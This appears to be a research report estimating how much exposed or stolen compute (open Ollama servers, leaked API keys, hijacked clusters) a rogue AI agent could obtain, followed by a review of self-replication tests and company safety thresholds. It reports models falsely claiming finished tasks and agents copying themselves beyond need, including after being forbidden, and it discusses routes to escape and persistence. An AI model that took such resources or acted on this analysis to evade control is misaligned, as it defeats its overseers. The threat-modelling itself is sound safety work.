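SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, is the most useful of these studies for judging how long a server lasts. The scans produced 7.23 million observations across 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. About 63,000 hosts (36%) appeared exactly once.

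Hosts in the persistent core therefore appeared about 240 times each, on average, in 293 days. Hosts that appeared 2 to 100 times averaged about 19 appearances. In total, the scanner made about 24,700 observations a day. If it recorded each host at most once a day, then an average of about 24,700 hosts were visible each day, which fits well with the one-day counts.

The servers are spread across more than 4,000 networks. One classification placed 56% of hosts on the networks of telecoms companies, including home internet providers. Another placed 32% on the networks of large cloud companies and 32% on telecoms and residential networks. SentinelLABS regards both classifications as correct and attributes the difference to the limits of classifying addresses. Between 16% and 19% of hosts could not be classified. Servers at small cloud companies were unusually persistent and were more often running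 a model when scanned. Home machines had more models installed but ran them less often.

These differences affect how easily anyone could remove a rogue agent from the servers. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server. A security team may not be able to identify the owner of a home computer, and would have no authority over the machine even if it could. But home machines seem to be less dependable, which makes them a worse place for an agent to run.

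More than 48% of hosts advertised tool use, a model's ability to request actions such as reading a file or calling another program. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk in its data because an attacker might trick such a system into carrying out privileged operations. But in Ollama the label describes the model rather than what the server is connected to, and the caller's own harness controls whether the model's requests are carried out. The figure therefore probably overstates how many servers an attacker could trick into running commands. It better indicates how many could supply the model for a rogue agent whose harness runs elsewhere. About 26% also had models built for multi-step reasoning, and at least 201 hosts used standard instructions that remove a model's safety limits.

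SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 hosts that combined high capability with high availability. On average, they were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models each. Their number is the best published estimate of how many exposed servers an agent could rely on from day to day. It may be too high, because SentinelLABS describes no step for removing decoys, which their operators try to keep online.

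### Which servers answer a stranger

Being reachable is weak evidence that a server can be used to run a model. Of the 155,423 Ollama listings that Hou and colleagues probed, 14.7% gave any reply, 4.5% listed their models and 0.19%, or about 300, answered a prompt.

An earlier version of the same study shows how easily such figures go wrong. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported that 309 of 384 sampled Ollama servers (80%) had replied and that 57% had answered prompts. The final version reported the same number of replies from a sample of 877, or 35%. More than half of those replies were canned text with no real content. Without them, the rate was 15%, in line with the full probe of all the listings.

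However, 0.19% is probably too low. A prompt gets an answer only if it names a model that the server has, so a standard test prompt fails on many open servers. Censys avoided this problem by sending two questions to every model that each server listed, and about 1,500 of its 10,600 servers (14%) answered at least one. In Cisco's test, 214 of 1,139 servers (19%) answered a simple request correctly. A scan in May 2026 got answers to unauthenticated prompts from 1,652 of about 5,200 servers (32%). It seems reasonable to estimate that between a seventh and a third of reachable servers answer such prompts, depending on how the servers are selected and what counts as an answer.

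*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* gives a lower figure for a different measure, the share of servers with a model loaded in memory when checked. This was only 8 to 12% in a sample of 254 European servers. But an idle Ollama server normally loads a model when a request arrives. Elzer and colleagues timed this on a real installation in order to imitate it, and the delay was under a minute. An agent that could wait that long could use many of the idle servers too.

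An answer from a server doesn't prove that it is running a model. Cisco's test was a simple sum, and Elzer and colleagues built a decoy that works out simple sums without any AI, because visitors kept sending them. Four of their decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses in 84 days, and 79% of the requests were only for the software version or the list of installed models. About three in five of the requests to generate text were arithmetic. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a criminal group also tests the quality of servers' answers before reselling access.

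A few visitors offered the decoys tools for reading and writing files, which Elzer and colleagues took as attempts to use the model as an agent. The researchers saw no sign that anyone used the servers to direct attacks on third parties. This is weak evidence that nobody does so, because a decoy with no model behind it cannot keep an agent going beyond the first few replies.

Decoys also make it riskier for an agent to search for servers. Censys's figures suggest that about half of the listed hosts are decoys, so an agent that tried ten at random would almost certainly contact at least one decoy. That would raise an alarm only if someone picked out the agent's requests from hundreds of thousands of others.

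### How large are the models?

Most exposed servers run small models. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of hosts, and that the two smaller size bands were nearly as common. Of the model files it observed, 72% were compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. In the European sample, two of the three most popular models had 3 billion and 135 million parameters.

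Censys published the sizes of the models that the exposed servers in its scan were running in September 2025. About 76% took up less than 5 GB and only 12.6% took up more than 10 GB, the size of a model with about 20 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Just over 1% exceeded 50 GB, and 0.07% exceeded 500 GB.

The size of a running model sets only a rough lower limit on the machine's memory. Someone might run a 4 GB model on a GPU with 80 GB, or run a large model slowly in ordinary memory with no GPU. Ollama accepts requests to download and delete models without requiring a password, so an outsider may not be limited to the models the owner chose.

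Direct evidence about GPUs is scarce. LeakIX mentions one server with a model occupying 42 GB of GPU memory. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found 17 servers with models in one number format and 13 in another, and inferred that these servers had recent data-centre GPUs because those chips support the formats directly. This inference is shaky because a model file can be stored on any computer, and ordinary hardware can run models in the more common of the two formats, though less efficiently.

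### From exposed to usable

These studies allow a rough estimate of how many exposed Ollama servers are persistent, open and large enough to run a capable model. The estimate combines samples from different dates that use different definitions, so it is reliable at best to an order of magnitude.

Roughly 20,000 to 25,000 of the 175,000 addresses that SentinelLABS recorded would be reachable at one time, and about 11,000 to 12,000 of these would be genuine servers with no password. A low estimate starts with the 1,500 servers in Censys's data that answered a prompt. Persistent hosts account for about three quarters of SentinelLABS's observations, so about three quarters of the servers visible on a given day should be persistent, which reduces the low estimate to about 1,140. A high estimate uses the 5,000 hosts that SentinelLABS found to be capable and highly available. The following numbers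 apply Censys's distribution of model sizes to both estimates.

| Size of the model running | Approximate parameters at 4 bits | Share of running models | Servers, low estimate | Servers, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 GB | 4 billion | 64% | 730 | 3,200 |
| Over 5 GB | 10 billion | 24% | 280 | 1,200 |
| Over 10 GB | 20 billion | 12.6% | 140 | 630 |
| Over 50 GB | 100 billion | 1.2% | 13 | 58 |
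| Over 500 GB | 1 trillion | 0.07% | 1 | 4 |

An agent that needed a model of about 20 billion parameters would have had a few hundred suitable servers worldwide, and one that needed a trillion parameters might have had one or two. The numbers could be higher if the prompt tests missed many open servers. Starting from all 12,269 of the servers in LeakIX's scan would give about 1,500 above 10 GB and 140 above 50 GB. These data do not easily support an estimate of tens of thousands of servers running strong models.

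The relevant row is changing quickly. If capability density kept doubling every 3.3 months after September 2025, by December 2026 a model of about 4 billion parameters could do what required 100 billion in September 2025. An agent that once had a few dozen suitable servers might now have several hundred to a few thousand. The real increase is probably smaller, because benchmark scores tend to overstate what small models can do.

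To install its own software on one of these servers, the agent would also have to take control of the machine. LeakIX found that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers in its scan (8%) were running old versions with a known flaw that allows this. If the same share of servers in the 10 GB row had the flaw, the agent could use it to take full control of between 11 and 50 of them.

The same data roughly show how fast new servers appear, which determines how many rogue copies could persist in the long run. SentinelLABS recorded about 150,000 more addresses than were visible on an average day, or about 510 new ones per day of the study. If half were decoys, 14% of the rest answered prompts, and 12.6% of those ran a model over 10 GB, four or five suitable servers would appear each day. This is close to the hypothetical rate of five a day used earlier, which sustained about 100 copies. The true rate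 is probably lower, because many of the new addresses belonged to machines the scanner had already seen and others vanished almost at once.

### Other software and idle GPUs

Much less is known about programs other than Ollama. Hou and colleagues covered 320,102 listings across 15 programs, and Hammouchi and Lenzini mention an industry scan of about a million exposed AI endpoints. Those totals include chat pages, demonstrations and programming tools, many of which would be useless for running an agent.

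The results are fairly reassuring for the programs most likely to run on strong hardware. vLLM serves models to many users at once, so it tends to run on powerful GPU servers. Only 19 of its 6,077 listings replied to the probes. Jupyter, a programming environment, would be more valuable to an agent than a model server because anyone who gets into it can run code on the machine. Of its 24,531 listings, 1,626 replied, but only with information such as the version, and none let the researchers reach a working session.

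ComfyUI, an image-generation program that people usually run on a GPU, was more open. About 5% of its 15,219 listings, or 770, accepted generation requests, and slightly more revealed their hardware. One published example had a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, 97% of it free. But nine obscure domains accounted for nearly half of the ComfyUI listings, so there may be far fewer separate machines than listings.

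All of these measurements date from April 2025, and they have gaps. One gap concerns Ray, a program that spreads work over a cluster of machines. Its control panel has no password because its developers expect a firewall to protect it. Attackers have already exploited exposed Ray clusters on a large scale, but Hou and colleagues searched for only one component of Ray and found 365 listings, of which four replied. A single exposed cluster could contain more GPUs than hundreds of exposed Ollama servers, yet it would barely change a count of servers.

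Idle GPUs are even harder to count. Internet scans cannot find a data centre server that has no program open to the internet, but such a server may still be easy to misuse because a former employee's login still works or nobody checks what is running on it. Cloud companies and owners of GPU clusters could measure how much of their hardware sits idle and how much is monitored, but the scanning studies don't include this data.

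## Leaked keys and hijacked machines: what criminals have obtained

Criminals also take over machines that scanners can't see, and they steal the keys to paid AI services. These thefts give a base rate for how much computing power an outsider can take and how long they can keep it. In 2026, thieves ran up as much as $1 million in charges at a single organisation, enough to pay for the use of far stronger models than almost any exposed server in the scans was running. But spending on that scale gets noticed, and ends when someone revokes the access.

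### How many keys leak and how many still work

A key is a long password that one program uses to identify itself to another. Programmers often paste keys into their code and then publish the code by mistake. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, searches public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new keys, passwords and other secrets in 2025, a third more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%.

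The AI figure overstates the number of keys that would give an agent a model to run on, because it also includes keys for search tools, databases and other services that programmers attach to models. Leaks of those keys are growing five times as fast as leaks of keys issued by the main model companies. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) adds that a vendor's count depends on what the software looks for and how it treats duplicates, so it isn't a complete count. Finding a key also doesn't show that it worked or that anyone abused it.

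Two smaller samples suggest how many do work. GitGuardian found 24,008 keys in one type of configuration file for AI tools, and 8.8% of them were valid. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the finished web pages of about 10 million popular sites, where leaks are easy to miss because they often appear only after a company has built and published its site. They found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, and 181 of them, about one in six, still worked. If the same rates held for all the AI keys on GitHub, between 110,000 and 220,000 of them would have worked. This estimate is very loose because keys in ordinary code may differ from keys in either sample. Some of the working keys will also belong to accounts with little credit.

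A leaked key that works at first tends to keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested keys that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. The share was 66% for keys from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025, so owners who revoke a key mostly do it early. Nearly 70% of the 2022 keys had been valid a year before the retest. About 8% of those stopped working during that year, and at that pace half of the rest would still work in the early 2030s. Many owners have been told about the leak, because GitGuardian emails programmers when it finds one and sent 2.5 million such warnings in 2025. Some don't replace the key because doing so might break whatever depends on it.

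Demir and colleagues found that keys stayed on public web pages for a shorter but still long time, 12 months on average. After the researchers wrote to the organisations concerned, about half of the keys disappeared within two weeks.

These lifetimes mostly describe keys that nobody is using heavily. A key that has worked since 2022 has probably never produced an alarming bill, either because no thief found it or because it doesn't give access to anything expensive. A thief who uses a key heavily can run up a large bill within days. In February 2026, somebody stole a Google key from a three-person startup in Mexico and ran up $82,314 in charges within 48 hours, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026). KPMG reports that the startup normally paid $180 a month, so the thief was spending about 7,000 times as fast as the startup.

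The same case shows that a key can become valuable after it leaks. Companies had published Google keys for harmless purposes such as displaying maps, and KPMG attributes part of the problem to a default setting that could give these old keys access to Google's AI models. The firm Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys in public view.

### Keys that buy answers and keys that rent machines

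A stolen key to a model provider's service gives a thief only the model's answers, and the provider can monitor the key's use and cut it off. But the way providers bill gives the thief time. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many providers set no limit on use, because they don't want to interrupt their customers' work, and add up the charges only at the end of a billing cycle, so the key's owner may first learn of the theft from the bill.

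Keys to cloud accounts, some of which can rent GPU machines, turn up in public less often. Demir and colleagues found 385 working keys: 283 for Amazon's cloud, 73 for Microsoft's and 29 for Alibaba's. To avoid doing harm, they checked with each service only whether the key was genuine, and a genuine key may only let its holder read one folder of files. Fewer than 385 of the keys could therefore rent a GPU, perhaps far fewer.

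Cloud keys are more common in places that companies believe to be private. GitGuardian examined thousands of code stores and software libraries that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. These contained about 2,000 cloud keys, and roughly half worked, compared with one in eight of all the secrets there. Keys stored alongside a running product are more likely to work because the product needs them.

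One stolen cloud login can give access to both AI models and machines. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a thief with a long-lived cloud key was at first denied access to the AI models, then obtained wider permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Unit 42 has also seen thieves use the accounts of senior developers, which can issue new keys and raise spending limits. An agent with such an account would not depend on any one key, so the company would have to find and close the whole account to remove the agent.

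### The market for stolen AI access

The security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's security business Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 in which the charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Mandiant contrasts this with illicit cryptocurrency mining, which uses up a victim's resources gradually.

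Thieves sell stolen AI access because they don't need $100,000 worth of answers a day themselves. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, describes one such business. One set of machines searched the internet for exposed AI servers. Usually two to eight hours later, a second set checked which models each server offered and how good the answers were. A website then sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60% below the official price and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

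The evidence for the scale of this activity comes from decoy servers, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions over about 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions to several groups, and by late January a separate campaign, which was looking for ways into companies' internal systems, accounted for 60% of the traffic. The sessions are good evidence that many people are looking for free AI, but they don't reliably show how much those people find, because the decoys had nothing to steal. Exposed servers running open-weight models can't supply the closed models of 30 companies, so the website probably got much of its stock from stolen keys, or from servers that held their owners' keys. Pillar Security sells protection against this kind of theft, and the post ends with an advertisement for it.

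Investigators with other clients describe a similar trade, which makes the picture more credible. Google found that some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others, whom it calls LLM mixers, pool stolen access from many victims and resell it. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one such service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Unit 42 calls these businesses transfer stations and says they can handle tens of millions of requests a day. Many customers are ordinary programmers looking for a bargain. In some of Unit 42's cases, thieves connected an accidentally exposed key to a transfer station within minutes, and the owner owed nearly $1 million by the time anyone stopped them.

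So an agent that went looking for leaked keys would face a lot of competition. Any key that is easy to find and gives access to a strong model has probably already attracted a reseller, whose customers may exhaust the account or cause the provider to close it. Prices also suggest that stolen access is still fairly scarce. Sellers offer a discount of about half, but if valuable keys were practically unlimited, they should undercut each other until access cost almost nothing. The $60 plan is an exception, since heavy users would pay far less than half the normal price.

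An agent might do better buying discounted access than stealing it, since it would need a way to pay but no skill at theft. The blogging agent discussed earlier would have had about $32 a week left after paying for inference. With a discount of 40 to 60%, it would keep between $99 and $133. But its requests would pass through the seller, and Unit 42 warns that some sellers record their customers' sessions or quietly route requests to inferior models. A programmer who gets an inferior model loses some money and time, but an agent that depended on the service for its own reasoning would become a different and weaker agent, perhaps without noticing.

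### What the stolen sums would buy

The table converts the losses into running time to make them easier to relate to rogue agents. It uses the earlier prices of $1 an hour for one agent's inference and $2 per GPU-hour for a rented server with eight GPUs.

| Loss | Agents it could run for a year | Time it could rent one eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| $46,000: Sysdig's worst case for one day, 2024 | 5 | 120 days |
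| $82,314: the Mexican startup, 48 hours | 9 | 214 days |
| $100,000: one day in Mandiant's cases | 11 | 260 days |
| $1 million: total at some organisations | 114 | 7 years |

A single successful theft could therefore support a small group of agents for a long time if the access lasted, but it doesn't. The thieves in these cases spent quickly because they were selling to thousands of customers and expected to lose the account. One agent running continuously would cost $24 a day, or about $720 a month. That would quintuple the Mexican startup's bill but add less than a thousandth to the bill of a company that spends $1 million a month on AI. Companies would probably take longer to catch one agent than they took to catch these thieves. These cases are a better guide to what would happen to a population of agents that was trying to grow, since each new copy adds to somebody's bill.

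Published cases are also biased in the other direction, toward large thefts. Incident responders hear about a theft when a victim calls them, and victims call when the loss is large. Thefts too small to notice don't appear in the statistics.

### When stolen AI runs an attack tool

Reselling is still the main use that investigators report for stolen AI access, but some people have begun to run agent-like programs on it. The best documented case is in Sysdig's *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), which describes how somebody found a stranger's Ollama server open to the internet and used its model to do the reasoning for an automated attack tool. The tool was a harness that ran elsewhere and queried the model at each stage of an attack.

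Sysdig recorded four sessions on the server on 12 and 14 June 2026, totalling about 15 hours. During that time, the developer added stages to the tool and rewrote others. All of the tool's targets were on private practice networks. Clark acknowledges that the developer's intention is unclear and, apart from the theft of computing power, might even be legitimate. The case shows that someone chose an exposed server to develop such a tool, but not that the tool could break into a well-defended company.

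The tool's requests named at least seven models. Three were closed commercial models, which an Ollama server does not have, so the developer had apparently built the tool for paid services and then pointed it at a free one. The other four were open-weight models, three with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The scans found that models of the smaller sizes are common on exposed servers. These servers are also free to use and have no quota, which suits a tool that makes hundreds of requests per attack.

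A rogue agent that borrows a server in this way shows its plans to anyone who reads the traffic, because each request has to contain everything the model needs to know. Sysdig could reconstruct the design of the whole tool from the requests alone. Few owners would read the traffic, however. Clark expects the typical owner to see only a busier machine and an open connection, since an owner who was paying attention would not have left the server exposed.

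Similar cases came before Sysdig's. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs (2026), the research group of another security company, caught three operators using its decoy servers to run attack tools or an AI coding agent. Elzer and colleagues, however, had seen no sign that visitors to their decoys were directing attacks on others, so the practice is probably real but uncommon. Criminals also use stolen keys to run attack tools. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool powered by such keys for sale on criminal forums.

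An agent can also help find more keys. In September 2026, Google described a group, apparently motivated by money, that broke into an organisation's cloud and set up a team of AI agents there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents compromised thousands of logins and keys in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without a human operator. People chose the goal and wrote the instructions, so these were not rogue agents. But the case weakens the assumption that an agent would gather keys only as fast as human thieves have.

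### Hijacked clusters and cryptocurrency mining

A leaked key lets a thief use computing power that somebody else still administers. Criminals have also taken control of the machines themselves, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, which means running a repetitive calculation that occasionally earns a payment. The closest precedent for a rogue agent with its own GPUs is ShadowRay, a series of attacks in which the attackers took over some of the exposed Ray clusters mentioned earlier.

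*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes the second campaign, which the security company Oligo identified in early November 2025. The attackers used hijacked clusters to find and take over others, so the operation spread by itself. They exploited a weakness that Oligo had already seen attackers use, though people still dispute whether it is a flaw. They mined cryptocurrency, stole data and flooded other websites with traffic. ThreatCluster's *ShadowRay 2.0 Campaign Targets Vulnerable Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* dates the start of the campaign to September 2024 or earlier, at least 14 months before Oligo's report.

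The ShadowRay campaign lasted fourteen months, but the attackers may not have held any single cluster that long, since they could have replaced clusters as they lost them. Even so, the campaign is evidence against the idea that neglect is mainly a problem of cheap computers. Companies build Ray clusters for demanding work and have good reasons to monitor them.

The attackers distributed their software through an account on GitLab, a site for sharing code. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* reports that the account was gone on 5 November 2025 and that the attackers were back on GitHub by 10 November, where they kept publishing updates despite several more removals. Closing the GitLab account cut off new instructions for five days but did not clean the machines the attackers already controlled.

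Hive Pro also notes that the attackers had to compete with other miners for control of some machines. A rogue agent would face the same competitors, who already know how to remove each other's software.

Much of the record on cryptocurrency mining doesn't apply to an agent running a large model. Mining consists of many independent guesses, so a hundred slow machines are as good as ten that are ten times faster, and losing one of the hundred reduces output by only 1%. The chain of sixteen gaming cards described earlier could just hold a trillion-parameter model, so the model needs every card. If an attacker keeps each card for 20 days on average, one of the sixteen is lost about every 30 hours. A miner would lose a sixteenth of the income each time, while the model would stop until the agent found another card and loaded the missing layers onto it.

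An agent also takes longer to start up than a mining program, which is small and begins earning money almost at once. Copying the 500 GB of a trillion-parameter model over a connection of one gigabit a second takes 67 minutes. An agent that kept a machine for only two hours would spend over half of that time copying the model. The same transfer takes less than two minutes for a 27-billion-parameter model, so agents built on small models could operate much more like miners.

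Miners can also turn a hijacked GPU directly into money with even a simple program, whereas an agent gains only the ability to think and must still do something useful with it. This may be why Google expects criminals to move from mining to reselling AI access, where the customers decide what to use it for.

The mining record is a better guide to where an agent could keep its harness and log, since almost any computer that a miner could hijack would do. Keeping access to a model would be harder. If an agent relied on stolen keys that each lasted two days after it began using them, it would have to find a new one at least every other day to keep running. A reseller with a steady supply of stolen accounts can manage that, but a single agent that lost its last working key would have no model with which to look for another.

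## Tests of whether AI agents can obtain resources and copy themselves

People planned most of the thefts described so far. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much of the same work an AI agent could do alone: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, and starting a second copy on another machine. By late 2025, the best agents succeeded at most of these steps in simplified tests. But researchers usually give the agent a machine or let it buy one from a simulated provider, so the tests provide little evidence about whether it could find one on its own.

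METR ran the first of these tests in 2023, to go with its threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. According to *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later benchmark, this early work found that agents with suitable tools could carry out simple but risky operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones, but struggled to complete long tasks.

### RepliBench

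*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is a much broader test. It works back from a successful replication to four abilities that an agent would need: obtaining model weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto new compute, and persisting there. It has 20 evaluations with a total of 65 tasks, although one caption in the institute's announcement gives the total as 86.

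In one task, an agent must sign up for an Amazon cloud account and complete simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it tries to move a model's weights to an outside server past defences of varying strength. In a third, it must set up a working copy of itself on a new machine, and that copy must then do the same. One persistence task requires the agent to build a system for controlling a network of machines.

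The institute tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when it faced only the hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, which give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the score is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

A score of 50% therefore requires a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. That low rate is more reassuring for tasks where failure has serious consequences for the agent. An agent can try ten times to open a cloud account and lose little, but a failed attempt to steal its own weights may set off an alarm, and its developer is unlikely to allow nine more attempts.

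Models did best where the interface was well defined. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a machine of the right size, and make cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simulated know-your-customer check, which required them to produce images of a person and a matching identity card. The institute expected newer image generators to improve this result substantially. Models also struggled to set up agents that kept running reliably and to get weights past the more realistic defences.

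Some failures had little to do with skill. Models reported finishing tasks they had never begun, refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated, or skipped a step that seemed ethically dubious. The scores therefore understate what the models could do if they tried to complete every task.

The institute argues that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate, at least in the threat model it considered. That argument applies less well to unsecured compute. An agent that takes over a neglected GPU server doesn't have to pass an identity check, so failing one in a test isn't evidence that it couldn't replicate this way. If the agent is built on an open-weight model, it doesn't need to steal weights either. It would then face only one of the three obstacles that the institute found in 2025, the difficulty of setting up a copy that keeps running, though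 it would also have to get into the server.

### How far the scores have risen

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Both were closed models, so neither could have copied its own weights without first stealing them.

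The report also gives the best score in each of the four areas, from the third quarter of 2025. These were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining compute, 46% for replicating onto it and 70% for persisting there. If each score were the chance of completing that whole stage, and the stages were independent, an agent would get through all four with probability

$$0.80 \times 0.84 \times 0.46 \times 0.70 \approx 0.22$$

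Guaranteed free compute would raise this chance only to 26%, because the agents were already best at obtaining compute. Free compute and an open-weight model together would raise it to 32%. Doubling the score for setting up a copy would alone raise it to 43%.

The true figure in 2025 was surely far below 22%, because the best scores in different areas may belong to different models, each score is an average over several tasks, and the institute says that real conditions would be much harder. It judged that models were unlikely to succeed outside the test. The comparison between stages is more informative than the total, and suggests that a shortage of machines was not the main obstacle for agents in 2025.

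Models have improved a great deal since then. The institute measured the length of cybersecurity tasks by how long an expert would need to complete them. It estimated that the length of task a model could complete had passed an hour by mid-2025 and was doubling about every eight months, which it regarded as an upper bound on the doubling time. At that rate, the length would now be between four and five hours. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two models from the second half of 2026, says they have the strongest cyber capabilities of any models the company had released.

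Attacking computers and running an inference server on an unfamiliar machine are different skills, but both involve long stretches of command-line work with a clear sign of success at the end. The newest models would probably score well above 46% on the stage that was hardest in 2025. That would make RepliBench less useful, since it can support an argument for safety only if models fail. The AI Security Institute points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

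### Copying on instruction and copying unprompted

Most tests tell the agent to replicate, so they don't measure whether it would try to without being told. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, cite the Fudan University study of March 2025, in which 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves from start to finish. They argue that results like this measure ability, and that the risk also depends on what an agent does when nobody has mentioned copying.

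Researchers ran 21 models as agents on a cluster of machines. Each model had ten trials in each of two settings. In the first, the agent was a service that answered requests and had to keep its own load at a healthy level. The instructions didn't mention copying, but the obvious remedy was to start more copies of the service. In the second, the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting copies down. The researchers recorded how often the agent made any copy and how often it made more copies than the task required, which they called overuse.

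| Model | Made a copy, heavy load | Overuse, heavy load | Made a copy, shutdowns | Overuse, shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 100% | 70% |

The first two columns of results support Zhang and colleagues' main argument. Under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 2.5 both copied themselves in every trial, so a test that recorded only success would have rated them the same. But Qwen always made more copies than it needed, while Claude never did.

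The second setting is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues think that a threat to an agent's survival can bring out aggressive copying that otherwise stays hidden, as it seemed to with the Claude models. But Qwen 2.5 changed in the opposite direction, from overuse in every trial to overuse in none. It also isn't obvious how many copies an agent needs when something keeps deleting them, so an agent that makes too many may be misjudging what its operator wants and have no interest in its own survival.

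The researchers also ran trials in which they forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself fell from 90% to 20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely. The paper's text says the Claude models in general complied perfectly, but its results show Claude Sonnet 4 still copying itself in all ten trials. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning turned off, did so in nine. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because those agents kept taking resources after being explicitly told not to.

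Threatening to shut down the agent if it failed its task raised o4-mini's copying rate from 20% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that self-preservation can override a constraint, but the difference is one trial in ten.

They also conclude that reasoning before acting makes agents copy themselves less recklessly. The first setting gives some support, since overuse by Qwen3 32B fell from 100% to 80% when it reasoned. For the second setting, they rely on a combined risk score:

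$$\text{risk} = \text{copying rate} \times (0.5 \times \text{overuse rate} + 0.5 \times A)$$

where $A$ is the total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper gives Qwen3 32B a score of 0.85 without reasoning and 0.70 with it. But without reasoning, the model had a copying rate of 100% and an overuse rate of 40%, so its score could not exceed 0.70 even if $A$ were 1. The underlying counts point in the opposite direction: 27 copies without reasoning and 42 with it. It is safer to ignore the combined score and look at the counts.

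For the closed models, a "copy" in this experiment was only a second harness that sent its requests to the developer's servers. All the agents had the operator's permission to manage the cluster and could make a copy with one standard command. So the study is good evidence that agents from 2024 and 2025 often took more of the resources within their reach than they needed, but much weaker evidence that an agent would look for a stranger's machine. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported no evidence so far of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

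### Self-replication in company safety frameworks

AI companies once planned to use tests like these to decide when a model needed stronger protection. For example, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a threshold for autonomous replication in September 2023. According to *Responsible Scaling*, by IAPS, a think tank that compared company policies with British government guidance, a model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, with a success rate of at least 10% on each. IAPS objected that the threshold was difficult to translate into a risk to society.

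A success rate of 10% corresponds to a pass@10 score of 65%. The best model in the first RepliBench results scored above 50% on three quarters of the evaluations. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the best models of 2025 were close to the old threshold or already past it.

By then Anthropic had dropped its replication threshold. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the second major version of the policy, which Anthropic dates to October 2024, had "downgraded" the threshold to a "checkpoint" without explaining why. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the checkpoint is the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. The policy mentions replication only in brackets, as an example of other capabilities that might deserve similar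 attention.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Its thresholds concern known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of these weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not replication.

Anthropic's policy already had no replication threshold when version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* wrongly dates the removal to February 2026. It compares the policy with Palisade's 2026 study of agents that break into vulnerable machines, and concludes that the safeguards came down in near-perfect step with the rise in ability between May 2025 and May 2026. The article is right that Anthropic weakened its treatment of replication, but the threshold was removed too early to support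 that conclusion.

The change has less practical effect than it might seem to. A model that crossed the 2023 threshold would have needed Anthropic's third level of protection, and Anthropic has since committed to maintaining or improving on that level because of biological and chemical risks. But no test result would now require Anthropic to make a decision about replication in particular. Anthropic instead argues more broadly that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and treats escape as one way they might.

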